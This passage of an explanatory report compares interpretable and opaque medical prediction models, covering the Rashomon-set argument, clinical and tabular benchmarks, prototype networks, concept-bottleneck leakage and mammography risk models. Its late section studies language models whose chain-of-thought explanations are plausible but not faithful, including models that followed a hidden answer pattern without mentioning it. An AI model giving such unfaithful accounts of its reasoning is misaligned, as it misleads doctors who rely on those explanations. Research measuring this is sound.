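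min over F₁ of L̂(f) ≥ min over F₂ of L̂(f)

F₂ is the full set of models, F₁ is the set of interpretable models within it, and L̂ is the error on the training data. Restricting the choice to F₁ may improve accuracy on new patients, because a flexible model can learn chance patterns that don't recur. Whether it improves or reduces accuracy depends on the data, so any claim that interpretable models give up no accuracy has to be based on experiments.

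Theory can still explain why the cost might be small. In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman pointed out that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a 1950 film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, studied the set of all the models that are nearly as good as the best one:

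Rashomon set = {f in F : L̂(f) ≤ L̂(f̂) + ε}

Here F is a class of models, f̂ is the one with the lowest error on the training data, and ε is a tolerance the researcher chooses. If the best model is wrong for 180 of 1,000 patients and ε is 0.01, the Rashomon set contains every model in the class that is wrong for at most 190.

The Rashomon ratio is the share of models in the class that fall inside the set. When it is large, at least one of the good models is more likely to be simple as well. Semenova and colleagues give an artificial example in which the simple models are drawn at random from 100,000 possible models. If 1% of all the models are good, 526 simple models will almost certainly include a good one. If only 0.1% are good, it takes about ten times as many.

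Real scoring systems and small trees are not chosen at random, so a more realistic version of the argument assumes that every complex model has a simple one close to it, and that similar models have similar errors. For example, if an additive model's curve for age has many small bumps, these assumptions imply that a smoother, easier-to-read curve close to it will predict almost as well.

### Why noisy data may favour simple models

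Medical outcomes are noisy, meaning patients with identical records can have different outcomes. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) argues that this noise is one reason for large Rashomon ratios.

A small calculation shows how noise can bring models closer together. If chance reverses a share ρ of the recorded outcomes, a model's error rate changes from e to

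e′ = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e

Suppose a complex model is wrong for 5% of patients and a simple one for 8%. If chance then reverses 20% of the outcomes, the models are wrong for 23% and 24.8%. The gap has shrunk from 3 percentage points to 1.8, so the simple model now belongs to a Rashomon set that includes every model within 2 points of the best one.

The argument by Semenova and colleagues also depends on how analysts respond to noise. It has four steps:

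1. Noise makes a model's measured error vary more from one sample of patients to another.
2. Error on the training data therefore becomes a poorer guide to error on new patients.
3. Analysts notice this when they test their models on held-back data, and they switch to a simpler class, such as shallower trees.
4. A larger share of the models in this simpler class are good, because adding complexity creates bad models faster than good ones. Among the good ones, there may be a model that is simpler still.

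The researchers tested parts of this on real data. In 19 datasets, the Rashomon ratio fell as they allowed deeper trees or more terms in a linear model. When they reversed up to 25% of the outcomes in 12 datasets, the number of good trees increased on average. According to *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), models of widely varying complexity can belong to the same large Rashomon set when the data are noisy.

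### What the argument does not guarantee

The guarantee applies to the true Rashomon set, which depends on a model's error across the whole population and not only in the training data. Developers can't observe that error, so they can't check whether the true set contains a simple model. If the set is small, the theory gives no guarantee that it does. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that the link between noise and large Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments. Their main results are about the number of wrong yes-or-no predictions, so they don't directly cover AUC or calibration.

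The tolerance allows some loss of accuracy. With ε at 0.01, a simple model in the set could be wrong for ten more patients in every 1,000. "Simple" also has a technical meaning here, so a tree with seven levels of questions counts as simpler than one with ten, though a doctor might find both unreadable.

More data can weaken the case for a simple model. In the researchers' formula, the main effect of noise on the gap between training and test error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of patients, so with 100 times as many patients it is a tenth as large. A result from one hospital's 2,000 records may therefore not hold for a national database.

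The amount of noise also depends on the predictors. A dangerous heart rhythm may appear random given only age and diagnoses, but be easier to predict from an electrocardiogram (ECG). Rudin (2025) accepts in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that the effect may be weaker for problems with little noise, such as recognising a chair in a photograph.

Rudin is much more confident about noisy tabular data, writing that very sparse models perform about as well as complicated opaque ones on most such problems. Breiman believed that accuracy usually requires complexity. Rudin thinks this was because the simple models he had in mind were linear regressions and greedy decision trees, not additive models or optimal trees. When Breiman and his co-authors published their tree-building method in 1984, computers could not search for the best small tree.

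Readable models can improve accuracy indirectly. Rudin describes a project to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York from very noisy records, some dating back to the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression, which power engineers could understand. Their comments helped her team correct the data and refine the question. The asthma rule in the pneumonia project is a similar case in medicine.

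To decide whether to look for a simple model, developers can first run several standard methods. Semenova and colleagues suggest that if the methods perform about equally well without overfitting, the Rashomon set may be large and the search worthwhile.

### Comparisons on patient records

The 2015 paper by Caruana and colleagues on pneumonia was also a test of accuracy. They compared an additive model that included pair terms with logistic regression and two opaque methods, using AUC. Their second task was to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, from almost 4,000 predictors:

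| Model | Death from pneumonia | Readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Additive model with pair terms | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |

The additive model did at least as well as the opaque models on pneumonia and almost as well on readmission. Logistic regression scored about 0.03 lower on readmission, which supports Rudin's point that the type of simple model matters. However, the researchers had helped develop the additive method. Also, an additive model with thousands of predictors can be read only one piece at a time.

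Four years later, Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues (2019) reviewed 71 studies of clinical prediction models in *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning over logistic regression*. The studies contained 282 comparisons of AUC between the two methods. In the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, there was no difference on average. In the 137 with a higher risk of bias, machine learning did better, by an amount equivalent to raising an AUC of 0.75 to about 0.81.

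The review did not quite measure how much accuracy interpretable models give up. Its machine learning methods included single decision trees, which can be readable, and a logistic regression with hundreds of predictors may be hard to read. The review also predates the best current opaque models.

In a study of drug side effects, an interpretable model was much less accurate than a neural network. Some drugs lengthen the QT interval, a part of each heartbeat that an ECG records, and this can lead to a dangerous heart rhythm. Simon, Trinkley and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable Machine Learning Prediction of Drug-Induced QT Prolongation*, used the records of 35,639 hospital patients in Colorado who had received at least one of 39 such drugs. When tested on 7,128 of these patients, the neural network had an AUC of 0.776 and the interpretable model had an AUC of 0.636.

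At the thresholds the researchers chose, each model flagged about 34% of the test patients. The network had an F1 score of 0.39, compared with 0.29 for the other model. Because the two models flagged almost the same number of patients, the higher score means the network found about a third more cases.

That is a serious loss, but the interpretable model was unusually crude. An algorithm sorted patients by diagnosis into four groups, including one for critical illnesses and one for heart disease. A logistic regression then predicted each patient's risk from only the group and the number of high-risk drugs. The network had more than 10,000 predictors and 12 million adjustable weights, and the researchers had chosen its design in an earlier study of the same population.

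The comparison therefore changed both the model's form and its inputs. A point score or an additive model given individual diagnoses and drugs might have made up much of the difference, but Simon and colleagues did not test one.

The network may also have had an advantage that would disappear in practice. Potassium and magnesium were among the drugs most strongly associated with a long QT interval, and the researchers think doctors probably gave them to treat or prevent the problem. The network could use these prescriptions, but the interpretable model could not. The records did not show exactly when patients received the drugs relative to the ECG, so part of the network's accuracy may have come from prescriptions that reflected doctors' existing concern about the QT interval.

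### Benchmarks from outside medicine

Recent benchmarks cover many more datasets, but most of the data are not medical. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets, 79 with yes-or-no outcomes and 137 with numerical ones. For yes-or-no outcomes, explainable boosting machines were slightly ahead, naive Bayes, an older method, did poorly, and the rest performed about equally. The differences were larger for numerical outcomes, where explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, did best and linear models were among the weakest.

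The study included no random forest, large neural network or other opaque model for comparison, so it can't show how much accuracy is lost by using an interpretable model. Among the interpretable models, the accuracy lost by choosing a more readable type varied. Optimal sparse trees had far fewer branches than ordinary trees and were only slightly less accurate. But on numerical outcomes, a plain linear model was often less accurate than another interpretable model.

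Hospital data may also differ from these datasets. Billa and colleagues removed columns with more than 30% of their values missing, then removed any row that still had a gap. Many hospital tests are done on only a few patients, so the same procedure could discard most of the record.

Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *XNNTAB*, did include opaque models, on seven datasets from outside medicine. This table shows the F1 scores for two interpretable methods and XGBoost, a popular program that combines many boosted trees:

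| Dataset | Logistic regression | Decision tree | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.815 |
| Credit | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.716 |
| Bank customers leaving | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.750 |
| Spam | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.957 |
| Car ratings | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.974 |
| Forest type | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.942 |
| Hand gestures | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.638 |

The better of the two interpretable methods came within 0.03 of XGBoost on income, credit and bank customers, which all involve people's circumstances and choices. It fell much further behind on forest type and hand gestures. This roughly fits the argument about noise, since a person's future behaviour is harder to predict than the type of forest on a plot of land. Medical prognosis is probably more like the first group. The comparison did not include an explainable boosting machine or any other additive model with curves, so it may overstate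 how much accuracy is lost by using the best interpretable method.

Elhadri and colleagues' own model, XNNTAB, matched or nearly matched XGBoost on most of the datasets. It trains a neural network, then breaks the network's internal signals into separate features and looks for a short rule to describe each one. The researchers call the result fully interpretable, but they acknowledge that the rules come after training and do not cover every feature. A typical prediction used 19 active features on the credit data and 115 on the forest data, and a doctor would struggle to follow either number.

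### Tabular foundation models

The newest opaque alternatives to interpretable models are tabular foundation models, such as TabPFN. Developers train TabPFN on millions of artificial tables. A hospital can then give it a table of past patients with known outcomes and a new patient's data, and it returns a prediction without further training. This suits medicine, where researchers often have few patients with known outcomes.

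These models can now handle much larger tables. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) report in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* that the 2022 version of TabPFN could use up to 1,000 past cases, the 2025 version 10,000, and TabPFN-2.5 50,000. They add that TabPFN-2.5 matched complex combinations of models tuned for four hours. Lotfian Delouee, In 't Veld and Schut (2026), in *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data*, put the limit for TabPFN 3 at a million cases. They also cite a study in which the second version of TabPFN outperformed all previous methods on tables of up to 10,000 cases.

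If that advantage holds for patient records, the older comparisons may understate how much accuracy interpretable models give up. An additive model that matched boosted trees in 2015 might not match TabPFN today. But no model can predict the part of an outcome that is random given the available predictors, so the advantage may be small on noisy data.

Lotfian Delouee and colleagues apply their framework to two clinical tasks, screening for iron deficiency and predicting heart failure. The framework ranks models on privacy, fairness, interpretability and other criteria. The eight models they chose include TabPFN 3 but no logistic regression, point score or explainable boosting machine, so the ranking does not settle how much accuracy interpretable models give up. A hospital could use the ranking to choose between foundation models, but not to decide whether it needed a foundation model.

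Some researchers are trying to make foundation models easier to inspect. Miftachov and colleagues replaced the last stage of one with a weighted average of past outcomes:

predicted risk = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ

Each y is 1 if a past patient had the outcome and 0 if not, and the weights add up to 1. If three past patients have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the first two had the outcome, the predicted risk is 80%. The researchers report that this version performed as well as existing foundation models on 55 general datasets. A doctor could look up the patients with the largest weights, but couldn't see why the model treated them as similar to the new patient, because an opaque network determines the similarity.

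Another model, GAMformer, uses the foundation model to produce the curves of an additive model. A doctor can read these curves, so GAMformer comes closer to meeting Rudin's demand.

A third approach compares parts of a patient's record with typical examples. In *An interpretable prototype parts-based neural network for medical tabular data*, Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026) built a network that sorts measurements into ranges, such as low or high albumin, finds combinations of these ranges, and compares them with combinations taken from real patients. They report accuracy competitive with widely used models on medical benchmarks. As with the weighted average, part of the comparison takes place inside a neural network.

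### What a small gap means for patients

An AUC gap of 0.01 or 0.02 is hard to interpret without a threshold and a number of patients. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 patients will have a complication, and that doctors investigate everyone with a predicted risk of at least 10%. Suppose also that every model is well calibrated, and that its scores (on the log-odds scale) follow two normal curves of equal width, one for patients with the complication and one for those without. The AUC then determines how many mistakes the model makes:

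| AUC | Complications found | Complications missed | Patients wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 768 | 232 | 2,086 |
| 0.84 | 759 | 241 | 2,169 |
| 0.82 | 741 | 259 | 2,329 |
| 0.80 | 724 | 276 | 2,483 |

If an opaque model has an AUC of 0.85 and an interpretable one has an AUC of 0.84, the interpretable model misses nine more complications and wrongly flags 83 more patients. If the interpretable model's AUC is 0.80, it misses 44 more complications and wrongly flags 397 more patients than the opaque model.

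The effect of a lower AUC also depends on how the hospital uses the model. If the hospital could investigate only the 1,000 patients with the highest predicted risks, it would find about 463 complications with an AUC of 0.85 and 446 with an AUC of 0.84. It would then miss about 17 more complications with the lower AUC, instead of nine more.

Whether this matters depends on what doctors can do for the patients they find. Nine missed cases of a treatable infection could mean several deaths, while nine missed readmissions might make little difference if the hospital has no good way to prevent them. The doctors who asked for a simpler version of the 2HELPS2B seizure score had to weigh a loss of about 0.02 against ease of use.

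Two models with the same accuracy can also be wrong about different patients. If each is wrong about 180 of 1,000 patients, they could disagree about as many as 360. Semenova and colleagues measured this disagreement within the Rashomon set and found that it tended to increase with noise. A hospital that replaces an opaque model with an equally accurate interpretable one may therefore find that the errors affect different patients.

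### How comparisons can mislead

Weak baselines can create a false accuracy gap in either direction. Interpretable models will look poor if the one tested just sorts patients into four groups or fits a straight line for age, as will opaque models if researchers use default settings or an old version. A study can also make interpretable models look better than they are by counting a huge decision tree as readable. Billa and colleagues limited their trees to six levels because deeper ones typically have hundreds or thousands of branching points and leaves.

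Researchers who introduce a method have an incentive to show that it performs better than existing ones. Billa and colleagues give the example of IGANN, a neural network that produces additive curves. Its inventors reported that it could outperform explainable boosting machines, but they had tested the boosting machines without pair terms. When Billa and colleagues tried a wider range of settings, the boosting machines often did better.

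Differences in testing can have a similar effect. Elhadri and colleagues tested their own model on five divisions of the data but, as they acknowledge, copied the scores of several competing models from papers that used only one. A difference of 0.01 between such scores could come from the choice of test cases.

Small samples make such differences harder to judge. If a model with a true AUC of 0.80 is tested on 200 patients, 20 of whom have the outcome, its measured AUC could easily fall between about 0.68 and 0.92. With 10,000 patients and 1,000 outcomes, the range narrows to about 0.78 to 0.82. Two models tested on the same patients share some of this error, so researchers can measure the difference between them more precisely. But a small study that finds "no significant difference" may still miss a gap that matters to patients.

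Selective reporting can make random variation look like an advantage. Suppose that ten opaque models are as accurate as an interpretable one, and that chance typically shifts each measured AUC by about 0.02. If these errors were independent, the best of the ten would appear about 0.03 better than the interpretable model on average. A researcher who reported only that model would wrongly conclude that interpretability reduced accuracy. Reporting only the best of ten interpretable models against one opaque model would wrongly favor the interpretable models.

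Rudin recalls that machine learning papers were once full of tiny accuracy improvements that "everyone knew" were suspect. She attributes them to practices such as preparing the data differently for some methods or repeating an experiment until it gave the desired result. This is her recollection rather than a survey of the papers, and supporters of interpretable models could use the same practices.

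AUC also does not show whether models differ in calibration. In the QT study, the neural network generally overestimated risk, and did so more than the interpretable model. After the researchers rescaled the network's predictions, the two models were similarly well calibrated.

A hospital could measure how much accuracy an interpretable model gives up on the hospital's own records by comparing a carefully tuned additive model with a current foundation model. It would give both models the same predictors, choose their settings without using the test patients, and compare them on patients admitted later. If it also wants a short point score, it should test that separately, because the score may be less accurate than the additive model.

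## Can models that read images, signals and text be made interpretable without losing accuracy?

Interpretable neural networks have matched opaque ones on a few narrow tasks, such as classifying the edges of breast masses and the patterns in brain recordings. They have done worse at predicting which women will develop breast cancer. Large language models can give reasons for their answers, but those reasons may not show what determined the answer. No interpretable model seems to answer open-ended medical questions as well as large language models do.

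Rudin is more optimistic. In an interview published as SPIE's *Beyond the black box* (2024), she said one of her main aims was to show that interpretability is possible "in many domains without sacrificing accuracy". She co-wrote the three studies that provide much of the evidence on medical images and signals, so independent tests would be valuable.

### Why a pixel is not like a blood test

In a table of patient records, a column such as age means the same thing for everyone, so developers can ask whether age is a cause of the outcome and give it points in a risk score. This is harder with pixels, because what a pixel shows varies between images. The pixel in row 400 and column 250 of a mammogram (a breast X-ray) may show a tumour in one woman and healthy fat in another, and moving the breast a few millimetres to the left would change what it shows.

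An additive model with a curve for each pixel would be simple in form but useless, because no radiologist could check a claim that brightness at one position slightly raises the risk of cancer. Words also depend on context, since "pneumonia" implies something different about the patient in "no sign of pneumonia" and "his mother died of pneumonia". A single voltage in a brain recording means little without the voltages before and after it.

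In a medical image, a feature such as a tumour's spiky edge can be labelled an effect of the cancer, but it makes no sense to label a single pixel a cause or an effect. Developers of interpretable models therefore use a neural network to convert the pixels into a few meaningful units, then predict the outcome from those units with a calculation that people can follow. The units are similarities to past cases in a prototype network and named medical findings in a concept bottleneck. In both designs, the network that produces the units remains opaque.

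### How a prototype network works

Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021), in *IAIA-BL*, built a prototype network for breast masses that radiologists had already found. The model first classifies the mass's edge, or margin, as circumscribed (sharply defined), indistinct (blurred) or spiculated (with spikes spreading outwards). It then uses the result to estimate the probability of cancer:

1. A neural network converts the image into a grid of 14 × 14 patches and describes each patch with 512 numbers.
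2. The model compares all 196 patches with 11 stored prototypes, each of which is a patch from a training image with a known type of margin.
3. For each prototype, it averages the nine highest similarities.
4. It multiplies these averages by weights and adds them up to get a score for each type of margin.
5. It combines the three scores into a probability of cancer.

The similarity in the second step depends on the squared distance d between the two sets of 512 numbers:

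similarity = log((d + 1) / (d + ε))

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Close matches count for much more than weak ones. If ε is 0.0001, the similarity is 9.2 for an identical patch, 2.4 at a distance of 0.1 and 0.7 at a distance of 1.

The last step is a short formula:

total = −16 × circumscribed − 10 × indistinct + 6 × spiculated

risk = 1 / (1 + exp(−(total − 155) / 100))

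With invented scores of −5 for circumscribed, 0 for indistinct and 20 for spiculated, the total is 200 and the risk is 61%. With scores of 10, 0 and −5, the total is −190 and the risk is 3%.

During training, the program moves patches closer to prototypes of the same margin type and away from other prototypes. It then replaces each prototype with the nearest patch of that type from the training images. A radiologist can look at the prototype, see which part of the new image resembles it, and check how much that resemblance added to the score. But the radiologist can't see why the network treats two patches as similar, because that depends on the 512 numbers.

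### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

A concept bottleneck model uses findings that doctors already have names for. One part of the model predicts each finding from the image, and another predicts the diagnosis from the findings alone. Developers need training images labelled with both the findings and the diagnosis. If the model wrongly predicts a spiculated margin, a doctor can correct that finding and get a new prediction.

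The diagnosis can only be as good as the list of findings, unless the findings carry hidden information, which researchers call concept leakage. Leakage can happen because the first part of the model usually passes on scores between 0 and 1 instead of yes or no, and small differences between scores can encode information beyond the finding itself.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 women all have masses with spiculated margins. Half also have an enlarged lymph node, which is not on the list of findings. If the developers train both parts together to predict cancer, the network may learn to give the two groups slightly different scores for spiculation:

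| | Enlarged node | No enlarged node |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 500 | 500 |
| Score for spiculated margin | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Risk of cancer | 90% | 30% |

A doctor would read both scores as "probably spiculated", but the second part of the model can use the difference to separate high-risk from low-risk women. Its AUC among these women would be 0.81. If it received only a "yes" for each woman, it would have to predict 60% for all of them, and its AUC would be 0.5.

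Leakage can also make a correct intervention harmful. Suppose a doctor examines a woman without an enlarged node, confirms that the margin is spiculated and raises the score from 0.85 to 1. If the second part is a logistic regression fitted to the scores in the table, her predicted risk rises from 30% to 98%, though her true risk is still 30%.

*Certified, Not Explained* (2026) notes that leakage inflates accuracy and makes interventions less reliable, and that concept bottlenecks give up some accuracy in return for findings that people can correct. A comparison that allows leakage may therefore understate how much accuracy is lost by relying only on the named findings. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that these models have no real bottleneck.

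Other researchers are less worried about leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defends it, and *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) treats some of it as harmless. Tolerating leakage may be reasonable when the list of findings is incomplete, because the hidden information may help patients. But a doctor then can't rely on the listed findings as the full basis for the diagnosis. In the example, adding enlarged nodes to the list would keep the accuracy and make the reason visible, although someone would have to label the nodes in the training images.

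The last step of IAIA-BL is a small concept bottleneck that predicts cancer from three margin scores. Barnett and colleagues finished training the margin classifier before they used any cancer diagnoses, so the network could not learn to encode extra information about the diagnosis in the scores. This greatly reduces the risk of leakage but may not remove it, because the model passes on raw scores, and a very high score for spiculation might partly reflect something else about the mass, such as its size.

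### Results for breast masses

Barnett and colleagues compared IAIA-BL with VGG-16, an opaque network, and with ProtoPNet, the earlier prototype network on which they had based their own. They also asked radiologists to estimate the probability of cancer. The test set had 78 images for the type of margin and 75 for cancer:

| | AUC for type of margin | AUC for cancer |
|---|---|---|
| IAIA-BL | 0.951 | 0.84 |
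| VGG-16 | 0.947 | 0.87 |
| ProtoPNet | 0.911 | |
| Radiologists | | 0.91 |

The interpretable model, IAIA-BL, matched the opaque one, VGG-16, on margins, but its AUC on cancer was 0.03 lower. Some loss is expected from a bottleneck, because IAIA-BL had only the three margin scores while VGG-16 could use the whole image. However, the test was too small to settle either comparison. The 95% confidence interval for IAIA-BL's AUC on cancer ran from 0.74 to 0.94.

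The conditions weren't identical either. The researchers chose the version of VGG-16 that scored best on the test images, which favoured the opaque model. IAIA-BL used a radiologist's markings of the important parts of 30 images, which VGG-16 had no built-in way to use. The researchers also left out 620 of the original 1,136 masses, most because their margins were obscured and a few because they had another type of margin, so the results cover fewer than half of the masses in the hospital's data.

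An interpretable design did not ensure that the model relied on relevant parts of the image. When the researchers first tried ProtoPNet, it was accurate on held-out images but often relied on tissue outside the mass. Only 51% of the pixels that most resembled its prototypes were inside the marked area of the mass. The researchers could see this and correct it by penalising resemblances outside the areas the radiologist had marked. In the corrected model, IAIA-BL, the figure was 94%. But by a stricter measure, only 41% of its most important pixels were on the part of the margin that the radiologist considered relevant.

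Barnett and colleagues argue that a probability of cancer alone is of little use in this setting, and that radiologists need the reasons behind it. Doctors recommend a biopsy for any mass with a risk above 2%, so changing a prediction from 95% to 5% would not change the decision. A model could still spare women a biopsy if it reliably identified masses with a risk below 2%, but AUC does not measure how well it does that.

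### Results for brain recordings

A much larger study, *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2022), used 50,697 EEG recordings from 2,711 critically ill patients at a Boston hospital. Its prototype network sorts each recording into one of six categories: seizures, four kinds of rhythmic or repeating activity that may harm the brain, and everything else. Because many recordings fall between two categories, some of the network's prototypes belong to both.

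The network had AUCs between 0.80 and 0.96 for the six categories. It was significantly better than SPaRCNet, the leading opaque model for the task, at recognising seizures and the four harmful patterns. This is the clearest case of an interpretable network keeping its accuracy, but the researchers started training from SPaRCNet's weights, so the improvement may have come partly from the extra training. The correct answer for each recording was also the one most experts voted for, and any two experts agreed on only 52% of recordings on average.

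On 1,500 recordings from another hospital, the prototype network's average AUC fell from 0.91 to 0.85. The "everything else" category made up 60% of those recordings, compared with 22% at the first hospital. The comparison with SPaRCNet used recordings from the first hospital, so it does not show which model performs better at a new hospital.

Barnett and colleagues also tested whether the network helped people read EEGs. Eight clinical workers who were not EEG experts, including a nurse and a technician, classified the same 100 recordings twice, two weeks apart. Half of them had the network's help the first time and half the second time. Their average accuracy was 47% alone and 71% with help, and every reader improved. They took 25 seconds per recording alone and 32 with help.

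The interface showed readers a matching prototype and a chart of the network's predictions. No group saw the predictions without the prototype, so the gain might have come entirely from following the predictions. The researchers also chose recordings on which experts agreed, and cases that divide experts would be a harder test. All seven readers who answered a survey said they would recommend the system for learning to recognise the patterns.

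*This EEG Looks Like These EEGs* (2025) reported state-of-the-art accuracy for a similar network that detects the brief discharges seen in epilepsy. The network compares each new recording with several past ones, taking into account the discharge's shape and its location on the scalp.

Hospital records that follow a patient over time are another kind of signal. In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) added an attention layer to StageNet, an opaque network for such records. The layer assigns weights to the entries in a record, which can be used to explain a prediction. The AUC fell from 0.958 to 0.944 for predicting death and from 0.860 to 0.845 for predicting a complication of diabetes. Fan and colleagues consider performance unharmed, and another measure for predicting death improved slightly. But the network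 remains opaque, and explanations added afterwards can do worse than random highlighting, as two common methods did in three of nine tests.

### Predicting breast cancer years ahead

Mirai is an opaque model that uses a woman's mammograms to predict her risk of breast cancer over the next one to five years. To find out what it relied on, Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024), in *AsymMirai*, replaced the image of one breast with a mirror image of the other. Mirai then consistently predicted a low risk, even when the images contained suspicious masses. This showed that it depended on differences between the breasts.

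They built a simpler model, AsymMirai, that uses only these differences. It keeps the neural network that Mirai uses to process images but replaces the rest with a short calculation. Ghosh, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Mammo-FM*, write it as

D = |Z_right − Z_left|

p = max ‖W M‖

R = ½ (p_side + p_above)

Z is the set of numbers the network uses to describe each location in a breast, so D is the difference between the two breasts. M contains the largest differences in each small neighbourhood, which makes the model less sensitive to slight misalignment. W is a set of learned weights, and p is the score at the location where the breasts differ most. The final score, R, is the average for two standard views, one from the side and one from above. A radiologist can see which location produced the score, but not what the underlying numbers mean.

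The simpler model was less accurate at every interval:

| Cancer within | AsymMirai | Mirai |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 3 years | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 5 years | 0.66 | 0.71 |

All three differences between the models are statistically significant, although Donnelly and colleagues describe their performance as similar. The differences also look larger when compared with chance (0.5). At five years, Mirai was 0.21 better than chance and AsymMirai 0.16, so the simpler model lost about a quarter of Mirai's advantage over chance. The true loss may be larger, because the researchers had trained AsymMirai on other patients from the same collection of mammograms, while Mirai had not been trained on that collection.

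The correlation between the two models' scores was about 0.7, so differences between the breasts account for roughly half of the variation in Mirai's predictions. Mirai must also use other information.

AsymMirai did much better in some patients, with an AUC of 0.92 for cancer within three years among 183 women for whom it highlighted nearly the same place at successive screenings. Checking for this consistency might help doctors decide when to trust the model. But the researchers found the pattern in a later analysis of a small group, and a fair comparison would need Mirai's AUC for the same women. Both models were less accurate for Black women than for white women, and using AsymMirai instead of Mirai lowered the three-year AUC slightly more for Black women (by 0.06, compared with 0.04 for white women).

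The location AsymMirai highlighted made some mistakes easy to recognise. In one woman, AsymMirai reported a moderate risk because an implant was missing from one of the images. In another, the technician had positioned a breast badly. Mirai correctly gave the first woman a low score but rated the second as high-risk, and a radiologist could not have seen why.

Opaque models have since improved. *MamaDino* (2026) presents a model that predicted cancer within three years modestly better than Mirai on its own test patients, and about equally well on patients from Oxford. An interpretable model that matches Mirai may therefore still be less accurate than the best opaque model.

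Ghosh and colleagues tried to improve on AsymMirai by applying its calculation to a newer image network, which they had trained on 821,326 mammograms. They trained the calculation partly to imitate Mirai's predictions. They report strong performance, including on outside data. However, the outside data recorded only whether a woman had cancer and included no multi-year follow-up, so those results measure detection more than long-range prediction.

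They also separated the network's output into 16,384 features. To describe each important feature, they set it to zero and chose the sentence in the radiologist's report whose match with the image weakened most. They call this link between feature and sentence causal, but it concerns what changes the model's calculation, not what causes cancer.

### Do language models give their real reasons?

A large language model can answer a medical question and write out its reasoning step by step, which researchers call chain-of-thought. The written steps may not be what led to the answer, even though they look like the explanation that critics of opaque models want. The model produces them in the same way as any other text, through billions of calculations that nobody can follow.

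Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what determined the answer, and plausible if it merely sounds convincing. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) uses this distinction to test commercial models on medical reasoning. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) illustrates it with a medical student who has memorised that elderly patients with sudden confusion usually have delirium. The student may do well in exams but be unable to recognise a patient whose confusion has another cause.

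One way to test faithfulness is to change the case. Suppose a model diagnoses delirium and cites a urinary infection. Researchers can delete the infection from the case and ask again. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have relied on the infection. They can also alter the written reasoning, for example by replacing a correct step with a false one. If the answer still doesn't change, the model may not have relied on that step. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026) describes an audit of medical reasoning that uses such alterations.

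*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* reports a "correctness paradox", in which correct answers often had lower causal faithfulness than incorrect ones. A hospital therefore can't assume that a model with high exam scores also gives explanations that reflect how it reached its answers. Asking the same question several times doesn't solve the problem, because a model can repeat the same misleading explanation.

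These tests need careful interpretation, though, because a correct answer may look unfaithful when the case contains more evidence than the model needed. If a patient has a fever, a cough and a clear sign of pneumonia on an X-ray, deleting the fever should not change the diagnosis. A good doctor would also give the same diagnosis without the fever, but might have cited it as a reason when it was present.

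Researchers also disagree about whether an explanation can be faithful if it omits something that influenced the answer. In a 2023 experiment, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often for new questions, but their explanations did not mention the pattern. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites this work, along with a paper arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning such a hint. An explanation might accurately describe some of the steps that led to an answer while leaving out another influence. But if a note says that a colleague suspects a heart attack, a doctor needs to know whether the model based its diagnosis on the test results or on the colleague's opinion. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) investigates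 how similar misleading information affects answers.

A model's written reasoning can be useful even if it does not reflect how the model reached its answer, because a doctor can check each claim against the patient's record or a medical guideline. A false claim is a good reason to distrust the answer. Even if every claim is true, though, the model might not reach a sensible answer for a slightly different patient.

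### Could an interpretable model replace a language model?

A simpler model may be better for some tasks. In *REACT-LLM*, logistic regression predicted outcomes from intensive care records far more accurately than Gemini-2-Pro. If a hospital wants the probability of one defined event and has a table of past patients, it has little reason to use a language model's written reasoning instead of a model trained on those patients.

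If the information is in doctors' notes, a hospital could use a language model to extract a fixed list of findings, such as fever or confusion, and then calculate the risk from them with a point score. This is a concept bottleneck for text. Passing only "yes" or "no" for each finding to the score would limit leakage, and staff could check each finding against the note. The score would miss any useful information that was not on the list, and the hospital could measure this loss by comparing the score's accuracy with that of an opaque model that used the full notes.

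Point scores, prototype networks and concept bottlenecks don't help when a doctor asks an open question, such as what could explain an unusual combination of symptoms or which test to order next. A point score needs a fixed outcome and a short list of predictors, and these questions have neither. Prototype networks and concept bottlenecks also choose among categories their developers defined in advance. No one has tested whether an interpretable model could answer such questions as accurately as a language model.

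## Do medical regulators require explainable or causal models?

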